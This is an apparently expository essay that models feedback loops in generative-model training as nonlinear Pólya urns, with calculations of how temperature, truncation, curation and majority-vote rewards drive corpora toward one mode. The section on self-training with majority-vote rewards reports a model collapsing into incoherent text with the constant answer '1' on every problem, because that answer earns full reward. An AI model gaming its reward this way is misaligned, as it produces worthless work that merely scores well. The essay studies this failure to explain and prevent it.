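The same transition occurs in a physics model of cluster growth. *Similarity of ensembles of trajectories of reversible and irreversible growth processes* (Klymko, Garrahan and Whitelam, 2016) describes a cluster that grows by gaining particles of two kinds, called up and down. The cluster's magnetisation, m, is the share of up particles minus the share of down particles, so m = 2x − 1. A new particle is more likely to be of the kind already in the majority, and J measures the strength of this tendency.

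*Large deviations in models of growing clusters with symmetry-breaking transitions* (Jack, 2019) models a cluster that grows one particle at a time. If the cluster's magnetisation is m, the next particle is up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2Jm)). The average magnetisation of new particles is then tanh(Jm), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The cluster can settle only where its own magnetisation equals this average, so m = tanh(Jm).

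The slope at the even split is J. If J is 1 or less, the only solution is m = 0, and the cluster becomes evenly mixed. If J is above 1, the even mix is unstable and there are two stable states, one mostly up and the other mostly down. The leading kind settles at about 75% of the cluster when J = 1.1, 86% when J = 1.25, and 98% when J = 2.

All of these outcomes are dominance. At J = 1.1, a cluster made entirely of up particles still has a 10% chance of gaining a down particle next, because the rule includes randomness, so the curve on the graph meets the right-hand edge below the top corner. Monopoly requires f(1) = 1, as in the power urn or the error-free majority rule. If the slope at the even split is above 1, balance will fail, but whether the minority survives depends on the ends of the curve.

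A constant preference for one colour changes the transition. Mori and Hisakado (2015), in *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns*, analysed an urn with this response function and a constant preference for red. When the preference is strong enough to give red 73% of draws at an even split, a stable state led by blue is possible only when J exceeds about 1.95. That state appears suddenly, at some distance from the red-led one, whereas without a preference the two states separate gradually from the even split.

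Near the transition, the urn behaves almost like a plain urn for any practical length of time. When p is exactly 5/6, the majority-of-three urn tends toward an even split, but very slowly. Franchini's formula implies that an urn starting at 55% would have to grow by a factor of about 10^195 to get halfway back to 50%.

Even above the transition, some urns stay near balance for a long time. Jack showed that clusters between the two stable states become rarer as a power of their size, not exponentially as earlier work had suggested, because some leave the even split very slowly. A corpus that is still balanced after a few doublings may therefore be on its way to dominance by one type of output. Klymko and colleagues note that once a large cluster has moved well to one side, it is very unlikely to switch, because each new particle hardly changes it.

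### Lock-in among people

The economist W. Brian Arthur used urns of this kind in the 1980s, partly in work with Ermoliev and Kaniovskii, to explain how one technology can take over a market. Each new user may make a technology more useful, more familiar or easier to adopt. If two equally good technologies enter the market together, a few chance purchases can put one ahead, and later buyers' responses can make that small lead last. Arthur called this lock-in, and the winner need not be the better technology. His response function is S-shaped, with two stable states.

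But popularity doesn't always sustain itself. Franchini discusses experiments by van de Rijt in which people answered questions after seeing how many others had chosen each answer. In one version, with about 3,500 participants and seven questions, one answer began with an artificial lead of roughly 110 to 10. An unappealing answer can lose such a lead even if its popularity persuades people. If 92% of earlier participants seem to have chosen it but only 80% of new ones do, its share falls, although far fewer might have chosen it without the lead. Lock-in therefore requires a response function that not only rises but also gets above the diagonal, where new participants choose an answer at a higher rate than its current share.

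Gelastopoulos and colleagues, whose work Franchini also reviews, separated two kinds of social influence. One is a gradual response, in which each rise in popularity attracts a few more people. The other is a "marginal majority" effect, a jump in an option's appeal when it moves from just behind to just ahead. In their model, the less appealing option can lock in if the size of this jump, M, is greater than d, the gap between the two options' chances of being chosen when they are equally popular.

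For example, suppose people who see an exact tie choose option A 45% of the time and option B 55% of the time, so d is 10 points. If taking the lead raises A's chance of being chosen from 39% to 51%, M is 12 points. The curve then jumps over the diagonal at a 50% share, so A can keep a majority once it has one. If the lead raised A's chance only from 41% to 49%, M would be 8 points and the curve would still be below the diagonal just after the jump. A could then lock in only if the gradual response were steep enough to lift the curve above the diagonal at some higher share.

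If the options are equally appealing, errors can shrink the lead that a jump creates, but they can't remove it. A jump amounts to an infinite slope, which stays infinite when multiplied by 1 − 2η, so even a very small jump is enough for dominance, however noisy people are. Suppose 10% of people always follow the majority and the other 90% toss a coin. The leading option then has a 55% chance of being chosen, and the urn settles at 55% and 45% instead of returning to an even split.

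Mori and Hisakado describe an urn in which some people always follow the majority and the rest choose independently. If the independent people are right 70% of the time, a wrong majority can last only if more than about 29% of people are followers. If the independent people are right only half the time, a wrong majority can last with any number of followers.

### An experiment that looked for the transition

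*Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (Hino, Irie and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments on whether people answering in sequence would cross from one regime to the other as the questions became harder. The main experiment involved 307 students at Kitasato University in Japan. For each question, students guessed whether an urn was A, which held mostly red balls, or B, which held mostly blue ones. Before guessing, each student saw the colour of one ball from the urn and how many earlier students had chosen each answer. A correct guess earned a few cents.

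The experimenters set the difficulty by changing the mixture of balls. A student's own ball pointed to the right urn with probability 5/9 in the hardest questions, and 6/9, 7/9 or 8/9 in the easier ones. There were 200 questions at each of the three harder levels and 400 at the easiest. On average, between 54 and 63 students answered each question in turn.

A simple theory of perfectly logical students predicts no transition, because it assumes that once one answer leads by two, everybody ignores their own ball and follows the majority for ever. A wrong start could then become permanent at every level of difficulty, unless a ball made the answer certain. If students still gave some weight to their own ball, their answers would keep adding new evidence, which could correct a wrong start if it was strong enough.

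To distinguish an urn with one stable state from an urn with two, Hino and colleagues measured how much the first student's choice affected later ones. They took the probability that a later student is right if the first was right, and subtracted the probability that a later student is right if the first was wrong. With one stable state, this difference should eventually fall to zero, because the urn reaches the same state whichever way it began. With two, the first choice changes the odds of reaching each state, so some of the difference should remain permanently.

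The difference stayed at around 0.25 at the two harder levels, 5/9 and 6/9. It became small at 7/9 and 8/9, but the error bars were too wide to show whether it was approaching zero. After about the fifteenth student, choices correlated at around 0.6 with the earlier majority and only 0.3 with the student's own ball, so the students relied heavily on one another but still used their own evidence.

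Sequences of about 60 students are too short to show a limit. The researchers therefore estimated the response function at each level from the students' choices and used it to calculate how the urn would behave over a million choices. At 5/9, the curve crossed the diagonal three times, giving one stable state on each side of an unstable one, and the effect of the first choice persisted. At 8/9, the curve crossed once and the effect faded very slowly. At 7/9, the curve ran so close to the diagonal that some effect remained after a million choices, though it was still falling.

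The result for the level in between, 6/9, is uncertain. The curve seemed to touch the diagonal without clearly crossing it, and the researchers say it is hard to tell from the extrapolated difference whether the limit is zero. They still count 6/9 among the levels where the effect persists, because of two further measures that combine the differences over the whole sequence.

The lasting effect of the first choice is weak evidence for a transition on its own, because a plain urn would show one too. Hino and colleagues note that in a plain urn with N starting balls, the correlation between the first draw and any later one is 1/(N + 1). An urn that began with three balls would therefore give a correlation of 0.25 with no favoured states. The shape of the measured response functions is stronger evidence, but it is incomplete. The researchers estimate that they would need about four times as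 many questions to be sure that the curve at 8/9 has only one stable crossing.

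## Which steps in training favour the majority?

A training loop locks in only if some step gives the more common mode more than its present share. Several ordinary steps could do this, such as adjusting how the model samples, keeping the outputs users like best, or rewarding the model for repeating its own most frequent answer. Each step has its own response function, and they don't all favour the same mode.

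### Sampling temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Before drawing a token, the sampling program usually adjusts these probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 1, nothing changes. Below 1, probable tokens become more probable, and above 1, the probabilities become more even.

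Suppose a model has learned that a share x of stories end happily, and that a single token decides the ending. The chance that a new story ends happily is then

f(x) = x^(1/T) / (x^(1/T) + (1 − x)^(1/T)).

Sampling at temperature T gives the response function of the power urn, with α = 1/T. If the share of happy endings is x = 0.55, a temperature of 0.8 gives α = 1.25, and 56.2% of new stories end happily. A temperature of 0.5 gives the exponent of 2 used in earlier examples. As T approaches zero, the share of new stories with the more common ending approaches 100%.

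Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, worked out what happens when these outputs go back into the corpus. Their loop starts with a fixed set of outside data. Each new output joins the corpus, and the model then trains on everything collected so far. If the corpus holds k items and the model learns the shares perfectly, a mode's share changes in each round by

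(f(x) − x + noise) / (k + 1).

The noise averages to zero, so the expected change is the same as in the urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth. The process is a stochastic approximation, meaning that it moves in the direction of f(x) − x in ever smaller steps, each with a random error.

The loop that Marchi and colleagues analyse with tools from control theory matches the power urn exactly, so theorems about the power urn also apply to it. If there are two modes (here, story endings), learning is perfect and the temperature is below 1, then from some point on every new story has the same ending. Marchi and colleagues do not mention urns, and neither do Alemohammad and colleagues, although they too use martingales.

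Marchi and colleagues prove a separate result for each range of sampling temperature, T. At T = 1, the loop behaves like a plain urn if the model's errors in learning the corpus average to zero, but even a tiny systematic error can shift the shares. They also doubt that the public web could behave like a plain urn, because every model that contributes text would have to sample at exactly T = 1.

Above T = 1, α is below 1 and the outputs become equally common. This also destroys information about how common each output used to be. Some outputs may instead get stuck near zero, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

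Below T = 1, the corpus collapses, but the theorem requires two assumptions. First, the temperature step must keep the outputs in the same order of probability while widening the relative gap between the most and least probable members of any group, as ordinary temperature does. Second, after each round of training, the model's probabilities must lie within some distance δ of the shares in the corpus.

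Marchi and colleagues prove that, for any group of outputs, with probability 1 either all of them become almost equally probable or the probability of at least one falls almost to zero. How close they come to equality or to zero depends on δ. If the group is still clearly unequal late in the process, the second outcome is nearly certain. Since this holds for every group, most outputs become very improbable and a few remain. A single output takes over, from almost any starting point, only in the limit where δ shrinks to zero.

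The condition on δ matters because a learning error can cancel a weak bias. At T = 0.9, a model that has correctly learned a 55% share of happy endings writes 55.6% happy endings. If it has learned 54.5% instead, it writes 55.0%, so a model that always understated the majority by this much would keep the corpus at 55%.

A mode also usually contains many different outputs. Suppose that 55% of stories end happily, in 1,000 equally likely versions, and 45% end unhappily, in only 500. Each happy version has a probability of 0.055% and each unhappy version 0.09%. If a temperature of 0.5 acts on whole stories, it squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the share of happy endings falls to 43%. Low temperature favours the most probable individual outputs, so a less common mode can overtake a more common one if its outputs are less varied. The identity α = 1/T holds for modes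 only if they are equally varied, or if the model chooses the mode in a single step.

Marchi and colleagues suggest applying their theorem to categories of outputs when there are too many individual outputs to learn accurately. But in this example, temperature reverses the order of the two categories, which breaks the theorem's first assumption.

### Truncation and guidance

Many developers also cut off the least probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With two modes and p = 0.9, f(x) = x while the leading mode has less than 90% of the corpus. At 90%, the other mode drops out and f(x) jumps to 1.

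Truncation alone therefore does not change a corpus split 55 to 45. In a replacement loop, though, drift only has to carry a mode to 90%, because truncation then removes the other one. If the program applies a temperature of 0.8 first, this happens at 85%.

Top-p sampling can remove a rare mode in the first generation. For example, if three of 1,000 training texts (0.3%) are poems and one token decides between prose and verse, sampling with top-p at 0.9 removes verse immediately. In a replacement loop, this loss is permanent, whereas unbiased sampling would probably have kept verse for several generations. In an accumulation loop, the three original poems stay in the training data, but no new ones are added.

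Image generators have similar controls. Alemohammad and colleagues describe them with a number, λ, which is 1 for unbiased sampling and 0 when every sample comes from a peak of the distribution. For a bell curve, they multiply the variance by λ before sampling. This is the same as sampling at temperature T = λ, because raising a bell curve to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T. For a diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise, λ is 1/(1 + w), where w is the strength of guidance towards the requested kind of image.

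In a replacement loop, the bell curve's expected variance is multiplied by λ in every generation, so at λ = 0.8, 11% is left after ten generations. But narrowing a peak doesn't necessarily move share from one mode to another, as the experiments with handwritten digits showed. At λ = 0.8, the digits in the tenth generation were still realistic and formed ten separate clusters, but each cluster had shrunk around a few similar images. As in the unbiased loop, the experimenters chose the digits, so none could displace another. For faces, a λ of 0.7 raised quality but made diversity fall faster than unbiased sampling did. The diversity measure didn't count different kinds of face, so it can't show whether one kind was taking over.

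Accumulating data did not remove the effect of this bias, just as it doesn't in an urn. Alemohammad and colleagues also trained each generation on the original digits plus the outputs of all earlier models. With λ below 1, the generated digits still moved away from the real ones, but more slowly than when the synthetic data came from the latest model alone.

### Selecting for content

A filter can also cause collapse without favouring the majority. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider hospitals and banks that can't share their records. Each keeps the synthetic data that most resembles its own small, unrepresentative sample.

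In their model, each generation draws outputs from a bell curve, keeps a fixed fraction of them near a target and adds these to everything kept before. They prove that the centre of the curve moves to the target and its variance falls to zero, even though the loop never discards old data. The proof assumes that the curve starts near enough to the target and stays near it.

The variance falls at least as fast as a power law in the number of rounds. Suppose a one-dimensional bell curve is centred on the target and each round keeps the half of the outputs nearest the target. Those outputs have 14% of the curve's variance, so each tenfold growth of the corpus cuts the variance about sevenfold. In simulations with 200 samples per round, Qiao and colleagues found a rapid collapse under replacement and a slower, power-law decline under accumulation.

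This is content-based selection, because the target stays the same whatever the corpus contains. If the target is an unhappy story, unhappy endings can take over even if they start at 45%. The same filter would favour the majority if the developers recalculated the target from each new corpus. If the two kinds of story form tight clusters and the target is the average of all the stories, the target lies nearer the larger cluster. Keeping the nearest half of a batch with 55% happy endings would then keep only happy endings.

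Human taste is a more common source of content-based selection. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and the user can choose one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of pictures that users chose this way. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, modelled a loop that trains each generation only on such choices.

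In this model, a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is a reward that measures how much people like that output. If K is very large, the probability of an output y changes from one generation to the next according to

new p(y) = old p(y) × e^(r(y)) / (average of e^r over the old outputs).

Suppose readers prefer unhappy endings, so that e^r is 1.5 times as large for them as for happy ones. The response function for happy endings is then

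f(x) = x / (x + 1.5(1 − x)).

This curve lies below the diagonal at every share between 0 and 1, so the share of happy endings falls even when they are in the majority. In one generation, it falls from 55% to 44.9%. It falls less when readers choose from fewer stories, to 47.5% with four and 50.0% with two.

An urn model based only on which ending was more common would predict the wrong winner. The table below compares the two kinds of selection in a replacement loop that starts with 55% happy endings. The calculations leave out sampling error and assume that readers choose from a very large menu.

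| Selection | Happy endings after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0.8 | 56.2% | 64.8% | 86.6% |
| Readers prefer unhappy endings | 44.9% | 13.9% | 2.1% |
| Both | 46.1% | 6.2% | under 0.1% |

With both kinds of selection, the low temperature helps happy endings while they lead, but speeds up their decline once unhappy endings overtake them. At this temperature, happy endings would need more than 84% of the corpus to withstand the readers' preference. If they started at 55%, they would lose to any preference for unhappy endings stronger than about 5%.

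Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the outputs with the highest reward, however rare they were at the start, provided their initial probability was above zero. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions. If readers like both endings equally, for example, curation doesn't change the 55 to 45 split. If they like verse best, by the same factor of 1.5, verse grows from 0.3% to 15% in ten generations and 91% in twenty.

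The proof does not account for finite samples, in which a rare mode can die out by chance. In a replacement loop with 1,000 stories per generation, each poem would have 1.5 successors on average, and all three lines of descent would have about a 7% chance of dying out early. Even so, a rare mode that people like will probably survive, whereas selection that favours the majority would eliminate it.

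*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports an experiment with the same kind of selection. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of equal size, and repeatedly retrained an image model on outputs selected by reward. The model produced more and more aeroplanes, the class with the highest reward. Aeroplanes had no initial lead in the data, so the reward determined which class grew.

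### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

The clearest real case of selection that favours the majority is in reinforcement learning. A program scores a model's outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For mathematics, the score normally depends on whether the final answer is correct. When nobody has supplied the correct answers, some researchers treat the model's most frequent answer as correct.

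Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, on its own solutions. For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions. A program found the most frequent final answer and gave a reward of 1 to every solution that reached it and 0 to the others. After updating the model on 16 problems, they repeated the process with the updated model.

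With only two possible answers, an answer wins the vote when it appears in more than half of the solutions. With three solutions, an answer with share x wins with probability 3x² − 2x³, the same function as for the customers who copy the majority of three earlier buyers. With 33 solutions, an answer with a 55% share wins about 72% of the time, and the slope of the win probability at an even split is 4.6. The reward always goes to whichever answer currently leads, whereas in Ferbach and colleagues' model it stays with the same content.

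The vote determines only the direction of an update, so a full response function for the loop must also include the update's size. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines this size under GRPO, a widely used training method. If a fraction q of the solutions receive the reward, each of these gets a push proportional to √((1 − q)/q). This factor is 3 at q = 10%, 1 at 50% and 1/3 at 90%. A wrong answer that leads a scattered vote with only 10% therefore gets a strong push per solution, although the vote is weak evidence for it.

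#### What the experiments found

Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems from outside those sets. At its peak, its accuracy was roughly double the original. When trained on two of the sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the reward and the distance from the original model rose sharply. By update 1,200, the model was responding to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1.

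The samples were drawn at a temperature of 1 without truncation, so neither a lowered temperature nor truncation caused the collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

This outcome only partly resembles an urn. If each problem had its own urn, the model would lock in the leading answer to each problem, and those answers would differ. Something like this happened when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on just 30 competition problems. Its answers to each problem became nearly unanimous, and its accuracy remained high. On DAPO, however, the answer 1 spread to every problem, including those where it can't have been the leading answer at the start. The researchers' explanation is that a constant answer earns the full reward on every problem and may be easier to learn than mathematics when the problems are hard.

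Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, report a case closer to the urn. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, AIME25, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 with top-p set to 0.9. The most frequent answer was almost always wrong, yet its average share of the solutions rose throughout training and approached 100%. Accuracy fell to zero, but the original model had solved only 0.8% of the problems, so the rise in agreement is the stronger evidence of lock-in.

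Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of voting error: the sample's most common answer may not be the model's most probable one, or the most probable answer may itself be wrong. Sampling more solutions per problem reduces the first error but does not correct the second. If the correct answer has a 45% chance and the only other answer 55%, the wrong answer wins about 72% of votes taken over 33 solutions and nearly all votes taken over thousands. A larger vote makes training steadier, but it also makes the response function steeper at an even split.

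Lock-in isn't always harmful here, since the most common answer is often correct. Wang and colleagues tested the basic majority-vote method on 30 combinations of model and test. The final model was more accurate than the original in 23, less accurate in four and had collapsed in three.

#### Breaking the feedback

Shafayat and colleagues also tried a version with fixed labels. They took a single vote among the original model's answers to each problem and used the winning answers as labels throughout training. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the original method's.

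Fixed labels help because the reward no longer depends on how often the model currently gives each answer. In the original method, when the model switches to the answer 1 on a problem, 1 becomes that problem's label, so training rewards the switch. With fixed labels, the answer 1 earns a reward only on problems where it won the first vote. Selection is then content-based instead of majority-favouring. The model may still settle on a single answer to each problem, and any mistakes in the first vote remain, but one answer can't spread to all the problems by becoming popular.

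Another remedy is to withhold the reward when the vote is close. Yan and colleagues accept the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the vote and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. A vote of 55 to 45 would fail the second condition. Their method also penalises rare answers that the model seems uncertain about, which favours common answers in a different way. On the Minerva test, with 32 solutions per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B peaked at 14.5% under ordinary majority voting before degrading, and reached 41.6% with the new method. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B did slightly worse on Minerva with the new method than without it.

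Outside evidence can move the tipping point itself. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, had a second language model turn each solution into a short program and run it. Solutions whose answers matched the program's result received extra votes. For example, if each matching solution counts three times, a correct answer that always passes the check needs just over 25% of the solutions to beat a single rival that never passes. The method raised one small mathematics model's accuracy on the 2024 competition from 15.8% under ordinary voting to 20.8%.

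#### How this differs from retraining on a corpus

A model trained on a corpus learns to reproduce the proportions in it. Reinforcement learning instead reinforces whatever earns the most reward, so the model can arrive at a strategy that was rare or absent at the start, such as answering 1 to everything. It also makes losing answers less probable, whereas an urn never removes a ball. The training loop has no growing store of old outputs to dilute new ones, although small updates and a penalty for moving away from the original model slow the change. Shafayat and colleagues therefore leave open how far earlier findings about model collapse apply to their method.

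Some earlier methods come closer to a retraining loop. They sample many solutions to each question from a model, keep those that agree with the most frequent answer and fine-tune the model on them. With two possible answers and one kept solution per question, the majority-vote formula is the exact response function, and any lead tends to grow. But Shafayat and colleagues note that researchers have typically run these methods for only one or a few rounds.

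## How many generations does a small bias need to lock in a corpus?

Suppose a developer samples every batch of stories at a temperature of 0.95. If 55% of the stories in the starting corpus have happy endings, 55.3% of the first batch will have them. If the model learns the shares perfectly, chooses the ending in a single step and gets no new human stories, happy endings would fill the corpus in about 61 generations when the developer discards the old stories. If the developer keeps them all, it would take far longer than any project could run. These results are calculated from a simplified model, not measured in a real system.

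### If each generation replaces the last

A temperature T acts as a feedback exponent α = 1/T, so a temperature of 0.95 gives α = 20/19, or about 1.053. If happy endings have a share x, their odds are x/(1 − x). Under the power rule, each generation raises these odds to the power α, which multiplies their logarithm by α.

At 55%, the odds are 1.22 and their logarithm is 0.2007. At 99%, the odds are 99 and their logarithm is 4.595. The log-odds must therefore grow by a factor of 22.9, which takes

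t = ln(22.9) / ln(20/19) = 3.131 / 0.0513 ≈ 61 generations.

Happy endings reach 58% after ten generations, 64% after twenty, 72% after thirty and 93% after fifty. In a corpus of a million stories, the expected number of unhappy endings drops below one after 83 generations.

The size of the initial lead makes surprisingly little difference, because the formula uses only its logarithm. Lock-in takes about 92 generations from a 51% share and about 47 from a 60% share. Temperature matters more, because when it is close to 1, the time to lock-in is inversely proportional to its distance from 1. A temperature of 0.99 therefore takes about five times as long as 0.95.

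### If the old stories stay

The lead is the distance between x and 50%. In the accumulation loop that Marchi and colleagues analysed, growing the corpus by 1% changes x by about 1% of f(x) − x. Near an even split, f(x) − x is the lead multiplied by α − 1, which is 1/19 here, so 1% more text increases the lead by only about 1/19 of 1%. As the corpus keeps growing, the lead grows in proportion to N^(α − 1), where N is the size of the corpus.

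To double a small lead, N^(1/19) must double, so the corpus must grow by a factor of 2^19, or about 520,000. Going from 55% to 60% takes slightly more growth, about 650,000-fold, because f curves slightly over that range. If the developer starts with 1,000 stories and adds 1,000 each generation, growing the corpus 650,000-fold takes about 650,000 generations.

If each generation instead doubles the corpus, the same change takes about 27 generations, by which time the corpus has grown from 1,000 stories to 134 billion. If the developer updated the model after every story instead of once per batch, about 19 doublings would be enough.

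The table compares the two loops at several temperatures. The last two columns show how many times larger an accumulating corpus must become when the model is updated after every story.

| Temperature | Feedback exponent α | Replacement: generations from 55% to 99% | Accumulation: growth that doubles a small lead | Accumulation: growth from 55% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 312 | 6 × 10^29 | 10^135 |
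| 0.95 | 1.05 | 61 | 520,000 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 30 | 512 | 10^13 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 14 | 16 | 1.7 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 250 |

Old data slows lock-in by diluting each new batch. If the original corpus and every new batch are the same size, the first new batch makes up 1/2 of the accumulated corpus, the second 1/3, the third 1/4 and so on. The bias shifts the corpus by only that fraction of what it would if the batch replaced all earlier data. These fractions shrink, but their sum grows without limit, roughly like the logarithm of the number of batches. The bias therefore keeps shifting the corpus, but matching more generations of replacement takes exponentially more data. When the bias is weak, one generation of replacement changes the shares about as much as growing an accumulating corpus to 2.7 times its size.

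The variance from sampling error depends on the squares of these fractions, and the sum of those squares is finite. Keeping old data therefore permanently limits drift but only delays the effect of a bias.

Many loops fall between these two extremes. Riis describes one in which each generation replaces only a fixed fraction of the corpus. If that fraction is a tenth, our bias takes about 610 generations to reach 99% instead of 61. If the developer trains on only the last ten batches, as in one simulation by Seddik and colleagues, it takes about 340. In both loops, the time to reach 99% is proportional to the average age of the training data, which is 10 generations in the first and 5.5 in the second, counting the newest batch as one generation old. When the developer keeps all the data and adds equal-sized batches, the average age keeps rising, so lock-in keeps slowing.

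### What the urn literature says about the speed

Franchini derives the same dependence on the logarithm of size for urns in general. When an urn starts with many balls, a color's share follows a predictable path that depends on its starting share and on the logarithm of the factor by which the urn has grown.

The N^(α − 1) rule has the same form as the earlier rule for urns that approach a stable share, where the gap shrinks like N^(slope − 1). Mori and Hisakado describe the speed of that approach with a timescale of 1/(1 − slope) in the logarithm of N. For a growing lead, the corresponding timescale is 1/(slope − 1). With a slope of 20/19 it is 19, so the urn must grow by a factor of e^19, about 180 million, for the lead to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7.

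The rule for stable shares fitted exact probabilities, calculated for up to 400,000 draws, well over most of the range of feedback strengths. The estimated slopes were badly off somewhat above the transition, probably because even 400,000 draws were too few. It would be hard to infer the long-run fate of a training loop from a few generations for the same reason.

Nakayama and Mori (2020), in *Universal function of the non-equilibrium phase transition of nonlinear Pólya urn*, studied how urns slow down near a transition. Near the transition, the first draw's influence depends on the logarithm of the number of draws divided by a scale, which grows without limit as the urn approaches the transition. At the transition itself, the influence decays as one over the square root of that logarithm. This decay doesn't occur in the power urn, which is a plain urn at its transition, so the first draw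 has a lasting influence.

The magnet urn with J = 20/19 has the same slope at the even split as our power urn, so a small lead also doubles when the urn grows 520,000-fold. But the leading colour settles at 69%, and a replacement loop with that response function would stop at about the same share. The doubling time for a small lead therefore holds for any response function with this slope, but the estimate of 61 generations to reach 99% depends on the power rule holding up to that share.

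### Drift against bias

The calculations so far ignore sampling error. Leaving it out makes little difference for a large corpus that starts at 55%, but at exactly 50% there is no lead for the bias to enlarge, so a replacement loop without sampling error would stay balanced forever.

With a million stories per generation, sampling error moves the share by about 0.05 percentage points in the first generation. The bias then enlarges this random lead while later batches add errors of their own. Near the even split, the combined effect is the same as starting with a random lead whose standard deviation is

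1/(2√n) × 1/√(α² − 1),

where n is the number of stories per generation. For a million stories at a temperature of 0.95, that is 0.15 percentage points. Half of all runs would then reach 99% within about 137 generations, and nine in ten would do so between generations 116 and 183. A perfectly balanced start therefore delays lock-in by about 76 generations compared with a 55% start, and either ending is equally likely to win.

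Larger samples don't delay lock-in much. Using 100 times as many stories makes the first random lead ten times smaller, but the bias increases that lead tenfold in 45 generations.

We can tell whether drift or bias determines the outcome by comparing their timescales. Drift takes on the order of n generations to change a balanced corpus substantially, while bias takes on the order of 1/(α − 1). Bias therefore determines the outcome when n(α − 1) is much larger than 1, and drift does when it is much smaller. Population geneticists use a similar comparison for slightly harmful mutations, which natural selection reliably removes only if their disadvantage is large compared with one divided by the population size.

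At a temperature of 0.999, for example, the bias alone would take about 3,130 generations to raise happy endings from 55% to 99%. With 1,000 stories per generation, n(α − 1) is about 1, and drift alone would take an average of 1,380 generations to leave only one kind of ending. With a million stories, drift alone would take about 1.4 million generations, so the bias would raise happy endings to 99% long before then.

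At 0.95 and 1,000 stories, n(α − 1) is 53. The bias determines how fast the corpus locks in, but early sampling errors can still reverse a five-point lead, so unhappy endings have about a 15% chance of taking over the corpus. With 10,000 stories, that chance is less than 0.1%. In Riis's loop with partial replacement, drift and bias slow down by the same factor, so the comparison doesn't change if n is the size of the whole corpus.

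Large corpora therefore protect modes from drift but not from bias. With a million examples, even the bias from a temperature of 0.9999 would matter more than sampling error in the long run. But the relevant n can be much smaller than the corpus. In the earlier example with ten stories per prompt, n(α − 1) would be only about 0.5 at a temperature of 0.95, and drift would matter at least as much as the bias.

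#### Rare modes

A bias that is mild for common modes can be severe for rare ones. If a mode has a small share x, the power rule multiplies that share by about x^(α − 1) in each generation. At a temperature of 0.95, this factor is 0.74 when three stories in 1,000 are in verse, so one generation removes about a quarter of the expected verse. The factor falls further as verse becomes rarer. The same temperature raises the share of happy endings by only a quarter of a percentage point in one generation.

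Suppose a corpus of a million stories contains 3,000 poems. Under the formula Suresh and colleagues derived for drift, poems would have an even chance of surviving about 8,700 generations of unbiased replacement. If the model instead samples at a temperature of 0.95, the expected number of poems falls below one after 17 generations, long before happy endings prevail over unhappy ones.

With only three poems among 1,000 stories, both random sampling and the bias affect how long poems survive. The bias raises the chance of a first new batch without poems from 5% to 11%, and it cuts the median survival of poems from about seven generations to about three.

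Under this bias, unlike under drift, what happens to a rare mode also depends on the size of the corpus. A mode with three documents in a corpus of 1,000 would have an expected 2.2 in the next generation, while one with three in a billion would have 1.1. These figures assume that the model makes a single choice between the rare mode and everything else. If every other topic were equally rare, temperature would not favour any of them, and the rare mode would lose no documents on average.

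#### The bias of the network itself

A real network also adds its own bias, which could outweigh the bias from a temperature of 0.95. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, measured this kind of bias by retraining small networks on their own outputs and comparing them with pure drift. Two networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data, so they lost diversity more slowly than under drift alone. A network that drew handwritten digits concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. It started with thirty kinds of digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), some of them rare, and within fifteen generations it drew only one. The two-mode loop collapses about as fast at a temperature of 0.8, though the starting mixtures differ too much for an exact comparison.

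### How many generations have there been?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many generations of models have trained on earlier models' outputs, but we can estimate it roughly. Text from language models became common on the web after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To complete a generation, people must publish a model's text, a crawler must collect it, and a developer must train and release a new model.

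The technical report *Olmo 3*, published in December 2025, describes a model whose web data ran to the end of 2024, which suggests that a generation takes about a year. If that is typical, the web had been through about four generations by December 2026, or about eight if the cycle takes half as long.

Even with full replacement, eight generations at a temperature of 0.95 would raise the share of happy endings only from 55% to 57.5%. At 0.8, the share would reach 77%. There has been enough time for a strong bias to visibly change a fully replaced corpus, but not for a small bias to lock it in.

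Counting generations from model family trees could give too high a number. Gilestro notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had passed three million models by 2026, most of them fine-tuned, distilled or merged from a few originals. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so it counts as a generation here. But a developer can fine-tune a model on human writing, or merge two models by averaging their internal settings, without training on any model's output.

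### Do new web corpora replace old ones?

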